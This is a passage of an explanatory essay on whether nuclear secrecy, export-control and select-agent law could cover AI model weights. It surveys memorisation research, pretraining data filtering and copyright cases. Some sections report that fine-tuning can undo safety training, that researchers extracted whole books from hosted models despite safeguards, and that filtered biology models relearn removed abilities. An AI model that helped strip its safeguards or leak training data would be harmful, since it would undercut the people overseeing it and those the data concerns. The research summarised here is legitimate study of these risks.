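# Nuclear Secrecy, Export Control and Select-Agent Law Applied to AI Model Weights

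## Model weights and the three kinds of law that restrict knowledge

In the United States, anyone may discover, publish, teach or sell most scientific knowledge without government permission. Three bodies of federal law make exceptions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, export control law requires a licence before listed technology reaches a foreigner, and the select-agent rules allow only registered people to hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

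These laws were written with documents, machines and vials in mind. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers. If its developer trained it on sensitive scientific data, anyone who has the file may be able to recover some of that data or work out things that are not in the data. It is unsettled whether any of the three laws covers such a file, or whether any of them should.

### How training produces weights

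A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units, each connected to many units in the next layer. The strength of each connection is recorded as a number called a weight. When a user types a question, the software converts the text into numbers, passes them through the layers by multiplying and adding according to the weights, and converts the result back into text. The design of the layers is called the model's architecture. Someone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model, but the architecture alone is not enough.

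Software sets a language model's weights through training, starting from more or less random values. It gives the network a stretch of text with the next word missing, compares the network's guess with the real word, and computes an error, L. For every weight w, it works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, then moves w a small step in that direction. The new value is w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training, called pre-training, in which developers repeat this kind of adjustment over billions or trillions of examples. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

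The resulting file is small. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026), a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, gives about 130 gigabytes for one copy of a model with 70 billion weights. That is a little under two bytes per weight, and the copy fits on a cheap portable drive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a much larger model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights. At the same rate per weight, it would take up a little over five terabytes, which would still fit on a handful of drives. The file is very expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy, which is a large part of why lawyers and officials have become interested in controlling weights. Someone who opens the file sees only numbers, though, and it is hard to determine how much of the training text those numbers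 retain.

A finished model can also be changed, or its abilities transferred. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, which adjusts the weights to fit the new data. It costs far less than the original training, and can adapt a model to legal drafting, add a laboratory's own records, or undo the developer's safety training.

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, so it doesn't require the teacher's weights. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

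### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users send it questions and get answers without seeing the weights. The developer can refuse customers, filter inputs and outputs, keep logs, and fix a fault for every user at once. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded by anyone, who can then run and alter them on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor their use.

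Bengio and colleagues describe finer levels of access, starting with models no outsider can use and moving through phone apps and programming interfaces. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without receiving it. At the most open level, developers release the weights, training data and code without conditions. For a law about weights, the most important level is the first at which outsiders can download them.

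"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, although journalists and companies often use them interchangeably. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code. Outsiders can then run and change the model, but they cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. This would make it harder for an official to decide whether a published file derives from something secret.

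Publication is also permanent. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real barrier to casual misuse, but removal does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. Licence terms offer limited protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese developers put Meta's open-weight models to military use, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade. The weights of a hosted model stay private only if nobody steals them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

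### Ordinary classification

The labels "Confidential", "Secret" and "Top Secret" come from a presidential order, currently *Executive Order 13526* (2009), not from any of the three laws. The Information Security Oversight Office publishes the order, and the directives that bind agencies are still based on it in the eCFR text of July 2026.

Under the order, information becomes classified only if it meets four conditions. An official with the power to classify must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, have produced it, or have had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight categories, including the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, and scientific and technological matters relating to national security. Finally, the official must conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and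 must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information stays unclassified.

The ownership condition prevents most private research from being classified. Suppose a company trains a model with its own money on text from the public web, and the model gives alarming answers. The government did not commission those answers and does not control them, so no official can classify them under the order, however much damage they might do. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, even when that research meets the ownership condition.

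This exclusion usually applies, but government funding can make its limits unclear. If a contractor or grantee produces information that they believe needs classifying, the order requires them to protect it and promptly send it to the agency concerned, which then has 30 days to decide. A university laboratory with a federal grant may therefore have to protect information temporarily. The agency can still classify the information only if it meets the ownership condition, and the order does not make every grantee's results government information.

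Two further rules in the order bear on AI. Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone. And people who reproduce, extract or summarise classified information need no classifying power of their own, because they only carry the existing markings over to the new document. Nobody drafting the order in 2009 had much reason to consider whether a training run "summarises" the documents that go into it.

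### What triggers the other three laws

Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, describe ordinary classified information as open until the government acts to make it secret. Each of the three laws at issue here applies under its own conditions, and none depends in the same way on an official's decision about each new piece of information.

| Body of law | What triggers it | What it requires |
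|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | An official's decision about information the government owns, commissioned or controls | Holders keep the information from people without clearance |
| Atomic Energy Act | The subject of the information | Nobody communicates it without authorisation, whoever created it |
| Export control | Transfer abroad or to a foreign person | The sender obtains any licence the rules demand before the transfer |
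| Select-agent rules | Possession, use or transfer of a listed pathogen or toxin | The holder registers first |

An American engineer may keep a description of export-controlled technology for life without a licence, but needs one to send it abroad or show it to a foreign colleague. Nuclear weapon design information of the kind the Atomic Energy Act calls Restricted Data is restricted even if the engineer keeps it from foreigners or worked it out alone. *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, a section of the Act published on govinfo, keeps the data secret until officials decide that they can publish it without undue risk. Anyone who owns a vial of a listed pathogen without registering breaches the select-agent rules, even if the vial never moves and nobody else learns of it.

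Of the three triggers, only transfer to a foreigner has so far led to a well-known order against an AI company. In June 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to apply for licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order covered products that customers used without holding the weights, so it leaves unclear what exactly had been transferred to the foreigner.

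### Three invented models

Arguments about "AI" in general tend to conflate cases that the law would treat very differently. This section separates them by using three hypothetical models, each with a different owner and a different kind of training data.

Model A is a general model, able to write, summarise and program, that a nuclear weapons laboratory has fine-tuned on Restricted Data to make it useful to its staff. The weapons documents used for the training are secret, but it is unclear whether the new weight file is also Restricted Data. If it is, the secrecy could cover the whole file or only the laboratory's changes to the original weights, which may be public.

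The United States government is already close to building something like Model A. *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, in Sandia Lab News, describes a prototype by Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the three National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) laboratories. Each laboratory trained a copy of the model on its own data, the software averaged the resulting weights into one model, and the next round began from the average. The laboratories sent weights between sites but kept their data in place, under a memorandum they signed to allow this. According to Carlson, the prototype used Meta's open-weight Llama models, scientific papers posted since January 2024, and a smaller body of the laboratories' own material, which Carlson calls proprietary and does not describe as classified. But Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA office that paid for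 the work, told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need to train and retrain models on its classified datasets.

The arrangement assumes that weights can be moved to places where the data cannot. The laboratories have not treated this as proved, since research continues into how to stop the model from memorising or replicating its training data.

NNSA has put OpenAI models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that the three laboratories share, and in June 2026 it announced a cloud service for Secret/Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon intends to let companies train models on military secrets in accredited data centres. Until then, models could read classified data but not learn from it. The difference matters a good deal for Model A, because reading a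 secret document to answer a question leaves a model's weights unchanged, and an administrator can fix the problem by deleting the document and the conversation. Training changes the weights, which contain no separate document that an administrator could delete.

Model B is a hosted general model that a private company has trained on a wide range of public text. It has never had access to a secret, but it is good at physics, and a user who asks the right questions might get it to combine public facts into an answer that falls within the definition of Restricted Data. The compilation rule in the executive order describes this situation almost exactly, but the order's ownership condition is an obstacle to applying it. The Atomic Energy Act has no such condition, and Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a model's answer could count as Restricted Data even if every ingredient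 was public.

They are less sure whether the weights file is itself secret. They suggest that open weights might be secret if the public can retrieve nuclear information from them, but that if a developer can block the dangerous answers, perhaps only the answers are secret. For Model B, the question is whether weights made entirely from public text can become secret because of what the model is able to produce. If they can, someone has to say whether that happened during training, at the first dangerous answer, or when the company found out.

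Model C is a biology model that a university trained on its own unpublished measurements of dangerous pathogens. Several of the doctoral students on the project are foreign citizens, and the group wants to publish the weights with its paper. Models of this general type are common. Bengio and colleagues list AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 among existing systems that make predictions about biological molecules, and researchers use such systems for ordinary science.

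Model C raises questions under two of the laws. The university may well have registered to hold the pathogens, but a file of numbers derived from measuring a pathogen is not a pathogen, and it is unclear whether any of the select-agent rules apply to it. Under export control, the students may count as foreign recipients even though they never leave the campus, because some disclosures inside the country are treated as exports. The same rules largely exempt research intended for publication. The university therefore needs to know whether the students may work with the weights before publication, and whether it may post them publicly afterwards. It needs the second answer before it uploads the weights because it cannot reverse their release.

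## Do weights contain the data they were trained on?

Deciding whether Model A's weights are secret, or whether Model C's may go online, requires knowing how much of their training data the weights still contain. They usually contain some of it. A large language model can reproduce a small share of its training text almost word for word, and keeps the rest only as looser patterns, if at all. The share it can reproduce varies widely between models, and between documents used to train the same model.

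### Memorisation and generalisation

A model has memorised a passage if someone who has the model could reconstruct the passage from it by any means. Extraction is narrower because it requires the model to produce the passage as output. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two because weights may contain text that no known prompt makes the model produce.

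Generalisation means learning the pattern behind the examples. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that adds two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before. A model might likewise combine a formula from a textbook with a measurement from a journal to work out a figure that appears in neither. This is the worry about Model B, and an official who searched its training data for the figure would not find it.

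An output alone doesn't show which of these happened. Cooper and colleagues treat the extraction of a long, distinctive passage as proof that the weights contain it, since it could not have come from anywhere else. Morris and colleagues are more sceptical, because a determined user can get a language model to produce almost any string. Their objection is a good one for short passages and leading prompts, but much weaker for a whole novel.

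### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training models on random strings of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits of information and each string carries 704. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have memorised them. The number of memorised bits is H(X) − H(X | model), where H(X) is the length of the shortest description of the data and H(X | model) is the length of the shortest description for someone who already has the model.

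The models were small, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters (as weights are usually called when counted). As the researchers added more strings, the total amount memorised rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or three megabytes. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

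Not every experiment gives 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range in earlier work at 2 to 4 bits, with the lower end coming from a test on invented facts. A random-data test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), modelled on the one by Morris and colleagues, gave only about 0.8. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00, possibly an underestimate, for one adapter (a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model). Because the figure varies between experiments, anyone who uses 3.6 in a legal argument should say which experiment it comes from. The adapter figure is still useful because a laboratory could keep its changes to Model A in a separate adapter file.

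These figures allow a rough comparison between a model with 70 billion parameters and a sensitive dataset the size of the one that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used to test biological safeguards in *Deep Ignorance*. That dataset has 24,453 documents and about 152 million tokens, since two passes through it came to 305 million. In *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024) estimate that a token from the 128,000-entry vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 takes 17 bits to write down.

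- The model can hold 70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits, or about 32 gigabytes.
- The dataset takes up 152 million × 17 bits = 2.6 billion bits, or about 0.3 gigabytes.

The dataset would fit nearly a hundred times over, or more than twenty times at 0.8 bits per parameter. But Llama 3's full training set of 15 trillion tokens comes to 255 trillion bits, about a thousand times what the model can hold. Ordinary text is more predictable than this count assumes, so it compresses to fewer bits, but nowhere near a thousand times fewer. A model of this size therefore cannot store all of its training data, though it could easily store a small dataset in full.

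What a model keeps depends on its training. The models in the noise experiment memorised small datasets completely, but they had nothing else to learn. Model A would start with weights already shaped by public text, and the laboratory's documents might have to displace some of it, so the model might memorise less of them. But text repeated many times in training is more likely to stay in the weights, and a laboratory with few documents may well train on them several times.

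Morris and colleagues found that once a dataset of ordinary text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less about individual passages and generalised better to text it had not seen. With the largest datasets, after duplicates were removed, models completed passages from the training set about as often as passages from outside it, and every apparent extraction came from generalisation rather than memorisation.

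### Whole books in the weights

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers had used for training. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, repeating this every ten characters to the end of the book. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent. To reach that threshold, a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87 per cent on average, because the probability of the passage is the product of 50 separate probabilities. As a check, they ran the method on books published after the models' training, and it picked up only copyright notices and popular quotations.

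Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception, though even it had memorised an average of only about 0.6 per cent of the passages sampled from Books3. Yet it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Passages that the model had at least a 1 per cent chance of reproducing covered 91 per cent of the Harry Potter book for Llama 3.1 70B, 25 per cent for the older Llama 1 65B, and 0.4 per cent for Pythia 12B, a smaller research model. For *Sandman Slim*, whose author is among those suing Meta, the figure was below 0.4 per cent for all three. The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a near-exact copy of the entire Harry Potter book from its first few words.

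If an official sampled a secret archive at random and found that a model reproduced 0.6 per cent of it, the official could easily miss one report that the model could reproduce in full. But popular books are a special case, because copies and quotations of them appear all over the web. Secret reports do not circulate like that, and a model would probably memorize much less of a report that appeared only once in its training data.

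Safeguards on hosted models don't always prevent the extraction of training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8 per cent of a Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. Most attempts on eleven books in copyright recovered 10 per cent or less.

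If little training text is recovered from a model, that may only mean that nobody has tried hard enough. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), further training increased the share of a book that models reproduced by a factor of 2.5 to more than 15. This happened even when the further training used only a different author's works, so the recovered text must have been in the weights already.

### Leaving the data out

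If an ability comes from particular documents, a developer who removes them before training should get a model without that ability. Several groups have tried this in biology.

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full body of text and some on a filtered version. Their stricter filter removed any document containing two or more terms from a blocklist of dangerous biology, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects, but much worse on the removed subject. They scored no better than chance on that subject when the test did not let them compare possible answers.

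The filtered models also resisted relearning the removed subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about it, more than ten times as many steps as safeguards added after training had withstood. But when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it competently.

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained the biology model Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion base pairs of DNA, the letters of the genetic code. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms, including humans, whose cells have a nucleus. The model predicted the sequences of these viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses were unrelated to laboratory measurements.

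Evo 2 had no unfiltered version for comparison. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained another family of models, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, at each size with and without viral proteins. The gap between the two versions on viral proteins widened with size. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but practically as much on other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored the ability, at a computing cost that an individual could afford. Maiwald and colleagues think the same holds for the language models in *Deep Ignorance*, provided that someone has suitable text.

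The paired models give stronger evidence than an extraction test can that an ability comes from particular data, because the two models in each pair differ only in their training data. They also show that the original training set is a poor guide to what an open-weight model will be able to do a month after its release.

### What copyright courts have decided

Copyright judges have already faced a version of this question, because a weights file that holds a book may be an unlawful copy of it. The United States Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, either directly or with a machine. Cooper and colleagues think that a model which has memorised a substantial part of a book may be a copy in this sense, even if nobody can practically extract the book. If so, every download of an open-weight model may distribute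 another copy, and a court could order the model destroyed.

Franceschelli and colleagues go further and describe the weights as a compressed version of the whole training set, like a zip file that loses some detail, with the prompt as the key. The capacity figures are hard to reconcile with this, because when the training data are a thousand times larger than the model, the weights can retain very little of most individual documents.

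American courts had not accepted the argument that weights contain their training data when Cooper and colleagues wrote in 2025. Ahmed and colleagues describe the two cases decided by then, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both judges held that training can be fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without consent. Both also noted that the authors who sued had brought no compelling evidence that the models reproduced their books.

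In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. OpenAI's models had repeated the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both the lyrics memorised in the model and those in its output could be infringing copies. The case was under appeal in January 2026.

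A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* the other way. Getty, a photograph agency, had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that any training took place in Britain. It argued instead that Stability's image model, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on the point.

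The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich judges saw lyrics the model had reproduced, while the London judge had evidence that the weights held no images. Neither court treated training on a work as enough by itself to make the model a copy.

Copyright is a poor guide in one respect, because it protects an author's wording but not facts. A model might retain none of the sentences in a weapons report but still be able to give one figure from it. The publisher would have no copyright claim, but that figure may be exactly what a secrecy law is meant to protect.

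### Rules that already reach trained models

Two American rules come closer, because they protect data for what people can learn from it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets approved researchers use individuals' genomic data on condition that they do not share it. In a March 2025 notice, NIH applied that condition to generative AI. A model might memorise genomic data and reveal it to later users, so researchers may not freely share a model they have trained on controlled-access data, even if nobody has extracted a genome from it.

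The Justice Department's bulk sensitive data rule, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect in April 2025. It restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other "countries of concern", or people and companies tied to them, access to large collections of Americans' health, genomic and other personal data. In one of the rule's examples, a US company trains a chatbot on bulk health data, and the chatbot can reproduce those data in its answers. The company may not sell subscriptions to customers covered by the rule, even though subscribers don't receive the weights. The ban applies even if the licence never mentions the data, because the company knew or should have known that these customers could get the data through the chatbot.

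Another example concerns a gambling company whose algorithm may reveal the personal identifiers in its training data. A US subsidiary of a firm from a country of concern licenses the algorithm and passes it to the parent firm so that the parent can recover the identifiers. The rule treats this as evasion. In both examples, the model was trained on sensitive data that someone can extract from it, whereas NIH considers only what data went in.

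### Three tests for a regulator

A regulator could base a rule for weights on what went into the model, what people can extract from it, or what it can do. That choice changes which of the three hypothetical models the rule would cover.

| Test | Model A: fine-tuned on Restricted Data | Model B: public text only | Model C: unpublished pathogen measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went in | Covers it | Does not cover it | Covers it if the law restricts the measurements |
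| What people can extract | Covers it if testers recover secret material | Does not cover it, as it has no secret document to give up | Covers it if testers recover the measurements |
| What the model can do | Covers it if its answers reveal weapon information | Covers it on the same condition | Covers it if its predictions pass a set level of danger |

Developers can apply a test based on training data because they know what they trained on, but outsiders find the result hard to check when a developer publishes weights without the data. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on biological models, adds that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model can do if its training data are proprietary or held by a state. The test is also too broad, because it would cover a model trained on one secret page among trillions of tokens even if the model had retained nothing from that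 page.

The rule also misses Model B altogether. It might miss a student model distilled from Model A's answers too, unless it follows the data through every later generation of models. A rule that did so could cover files with hardly any connection to the original documents. Abilities can also return by other routes. Maiwald and colleagues found that training on measurements of non-viral proteins restored part of a filtered model's skill with viral ones.

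Extraction tests are fairer to a developer whose model has kept nothing, because they are run on the model itself. But failure to extract data proves little, because the result depends on who tried and for how long. A clean result can also go out of date after publication, when nobody can recall the file. The tests can raise false alarms too, since a model may infer a restricted fact from public ones or repeat something from the tester's prompt. Testers who look only for matching wording will pass a model that gives the same facts in different words.

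Only a test of what a model can do covers Model B, because such a test ignores where the ability came from. But testers have to measure proxies for danger. O'Brien and colleagues used questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats, and found that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original version. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet converts a protein model's scores into a level of biological risk. Scores also depend on what the user supplies, since the filtered models could take the answer from their prompts when it was there.

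The threshold at which the law would apply is also hard to set. A low threshold would cover any model that is good at physics, while a high one would miss a model that becomes dangerous after a little fine-tuning. Only people with clearances could test models for nuclear secrets, because testers cannot recognise a secret answer unless they already know the secret.

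## How United States law made nuclear information secret from birth

A person who tests a model for nuclear secrets needs a clearance because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted a whole subject rather than specific documents. The version Congress passed in 1954 is still in force. The law applies to private inventors as much as to weapons laboratories, but the government has seldom used it against private people and has only once gone to court against someone who refused to comply.

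### From voluntary silence to a statute

Physicists tried to keep nuclear research secret before any official asked them to. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of these controls, describes how Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, tried from February 1939 to persuade American, British and French colleagues to hold back their results. The first attempts failed. In April 1940 an admiral observing a government committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves, since the government would do nothing. By June, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reading papers on fission before publication and sending the sensitive ones only to a few researchers. Journals would eventually print those papers with their original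 dates, so the authors kept the credit.

Withholding papers may well have slowed the German programme. One withheld paper reported a measurement that German scientists got wrong, which committed them to a reactor material they could never get enough of. But the silence also alerted a Soviet expert, who noticed how little American journals were publishing on the atomic nucleus and concluded that the United States had classified the field.

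The Army took over the bomb project in 1942 and strictly enforced a rule that people should receive only the information they needed for their jobs. Szilard complained to a Senate committee in December 1945 that such rules had kept American scientists from realising, until the British told them in 1941, that enough bomb material could be produced.

After the war, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only "related technical information". Congress could not find a workable line between the two. One witness told the senators that in his experience the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion". News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada broke early in 1946, when members of Congress already doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough. The law that took effect on 1 August 1946 restricted almost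 all information about atomic energy, whether basic or applied.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear information secret regardless of who produced it. This made less difference in 1946 than it does now, because the government owned nearly all the fissionable material in the country and controlled every stage of the work, so most atomic information came from its own facilities. The 1954 Act changed this by opening the field to companies that wanted to build power reactors. Congress kept the old approach to secrecy but made release easier. Under the 1946 Act, officials could release information only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security", whereas the 1954 Act lets them release it if there is no "undue risk".

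### What counts as Restricted Data

The Act's definition of Restricted Data begins with "all data concerning" three subjects, and it does not depend on who produced the data or whether the sources were public. The Department of Energy's glossary entry *Restricted Data* paraphrases "data" as "information".

The first subject is the design, manufacture or utilisation of atomic weapons. The 1954 Act added "design" to the earlier Act's list of manufacture and utilisation.

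The second category in the definition is the production of special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium. A new way of enriching uranium falls within the definition even if its inventor only wants to fuel power stations. The third is the use of that material to produce energy, which, read literally, covers the workings of every commercial reactor.

Universities can teach nuclear engineering because the definition excludes data that officials have declassified or removed from the category. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* and the section after it require officials to continuously review Restricted Data and declassify whatever passes the "undue risk" test. The "Commission" was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose powers over classification now belong to the Department of Energy. Officials can release whole subject areas this way, and people who write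 about a released subject don't need individual permission.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data*, as it stood in August 2026, the department's Director of the Office of Classification may decide that new information in a declassified area warrants classification, unless it is already widespread in the open literature. An unauthorised disclosure doesn't automatically declassify information. If the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough, officials will consider declassification, but in the meantime people with access must not confirm that the published information is accurate or classified.

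### When secrecy begins

Restricted Data becomes secret without any official's decision, so lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". The Act restricts what people do with such information after they produce it, but does not forbid them to produce it. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* points out that inventors without a clearance could lose the right to possess their own work.

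In practice the government has not always applied the doctrine so strictly. AEC notices from 1967 and 1972 let researchers work openly on most methods of separating isotopes, the process used to enrich uranium, until a method showed "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities. The restrictions applied from that point, which *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* jokingly calls the information's adolescence.

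A second softening came in 1998, after public interest groups objected to the idea of privately generated Restricted Data. The Department of Energy adopted a rule that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify such information, and must do so personally and in writing. A version of the rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Can information generated by private entities*, also requires a public notice, which need not reveal details.

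This rule is hard to reconcile with the Act. If information is secret from birth, the Secretary's signature only confirms its status, and a physicist who publishes a week before the Secretary signs may already have communicated Restricted Data. But if the signature makes the information secret, private work isn't secret from birth. No court has had to choose between these readings.

### The lesser classes

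Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. The 1954 Act created the class for information that relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons, such as stockpile numbers and storage sites. The Energy and Defense Departments jointly decide what to move into this class, and military personnel can then see that information with an ordinary military clearance. A similar class covers intelligence about other countries' nuclear programmes.

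For decades officials could not reverse such a move. In August 2011 the Energy Secretary, Steven Chu, asked Congress to allow it, because some weapon design information had ended up in the less protected class. *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, cites an earlier statement by a department official that the class contained "some of the most sensitive design information". Congress agreed in the 2013 defence authorisation act, which became law on 2 January that year. The two departments may now restore weapon design information to Restricted Data if they jointly find that the original reason for moving it has gone or diminished, that it would be better protected there, and that restoring it serves national security. For foreign nuclear information, the Energy Department makes the same findings jointly with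 the Director of National Intelligence instead of the Defense Department.

Aftergood pointed out in *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* (2012) that the public would barely notice the change, because it could see neither class of information. The change did not let officials recall information they had already made public.

Officials have a weaker tool for restricting some released information, called Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. Congress created it in 1981, when officials regretted parts of the large declassifications of 1955 to 1978 and India's 1974 nuclear test had added to their concern. The U.S. Code's *Dissemination of unclassified information* lets the Energy Secretary restrict information about the design of nuclear facilities, their security, and weapons whose design, manufacture or use appeared in declassified data. Since 1983 the power has applied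 only to atomic energy defence programmes.

Before restricting any information, the Secretary must find that its spread could reasonably be expected to cause significant harm by making illegal weapons production, theft or sabotage significantly more likely. The definition of Restricted Data has no such harm test. A court can review the Secretary's decision, and each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $100,000. The department's regulations also limited the category to government information, so it does not cover a private inventor's own work. A review group that reported in 1997 wanted to limit it to security information, arguing that technical information which needs protection should stay classified.

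### Access, crimes and injunctions

To see Restricted Data, a person needs a clearance and a reason connected with their work. The Energy Department's "Q" clearance gives access to all levels, while its "L" clearance is more limited. Defence Department staff, contractors and members of the armed forces can get access if their agency certifies that they need it and finds that access would not endanger national security. Since 1955, companies have also been able to apply for permits to use Restricted Data on civil uses of atomic energy.

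Sharing secret nuclear information with other countries requires a formal agreement. An agreement on civil nuclear power cannot include weapon design. The President may authorise an exchange of information about atomic weapons to improve another nation's weapons only if that nation has already made substantial progress in developing them.

The main crimes appear in two sections of the U.S. Code, *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, and in the sections around them.

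| Conduct | Who can commit it | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use the data in either way | Ten years and a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
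| Removing, altering or destroying certain material that contains it | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and a $20,000 fine |
| Communicating it to an unauthorised person | Current and former federal employees, contractors, licensees and members of the armed forces | Knowing or having reason to believe that the data are restricted and the recipient unauthorised | A $12,500 fine |

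Until 1969 the intentional crimes could carry the death penalty. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges for any of the first four.

The second row poses the greatest risk to a private publisher, because it requires no wish to do harm and the advantage can go to "any foreign nation", including a friendly one. The publisher must still have reason to believe that someone will use the data in one of the two ways, so carelessness alone is not enough. The crime of acquiring the data is narrower still, and does not cover a curious person who reads a secret document with no wish to help or harm anyone.

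The communication crimes cover documents, sketches, plans, instruments and "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data". The list also includes "model", by which Congress in 1954 can only have meant a physical model or something like it.

Under the U.S. Code, the FBI investigates suspected crimes and only the Attorney General can bring a case. The Attorney General can also act before a crime takes place. Under the injunction provision, printed after the Code's *Photographing, etc., of Commission installations; penalty*, a court may order someone to stop when officials judge that the person "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation. If the planned violation is publishing an article, the order is a prior restraint, which stops speech before anyone has heard it. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment afterwards.

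### Private people who produced nuclear secrets

The government has stopped private people from publishing nuclear information mostly by asking them not to. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 copies it had already printed.

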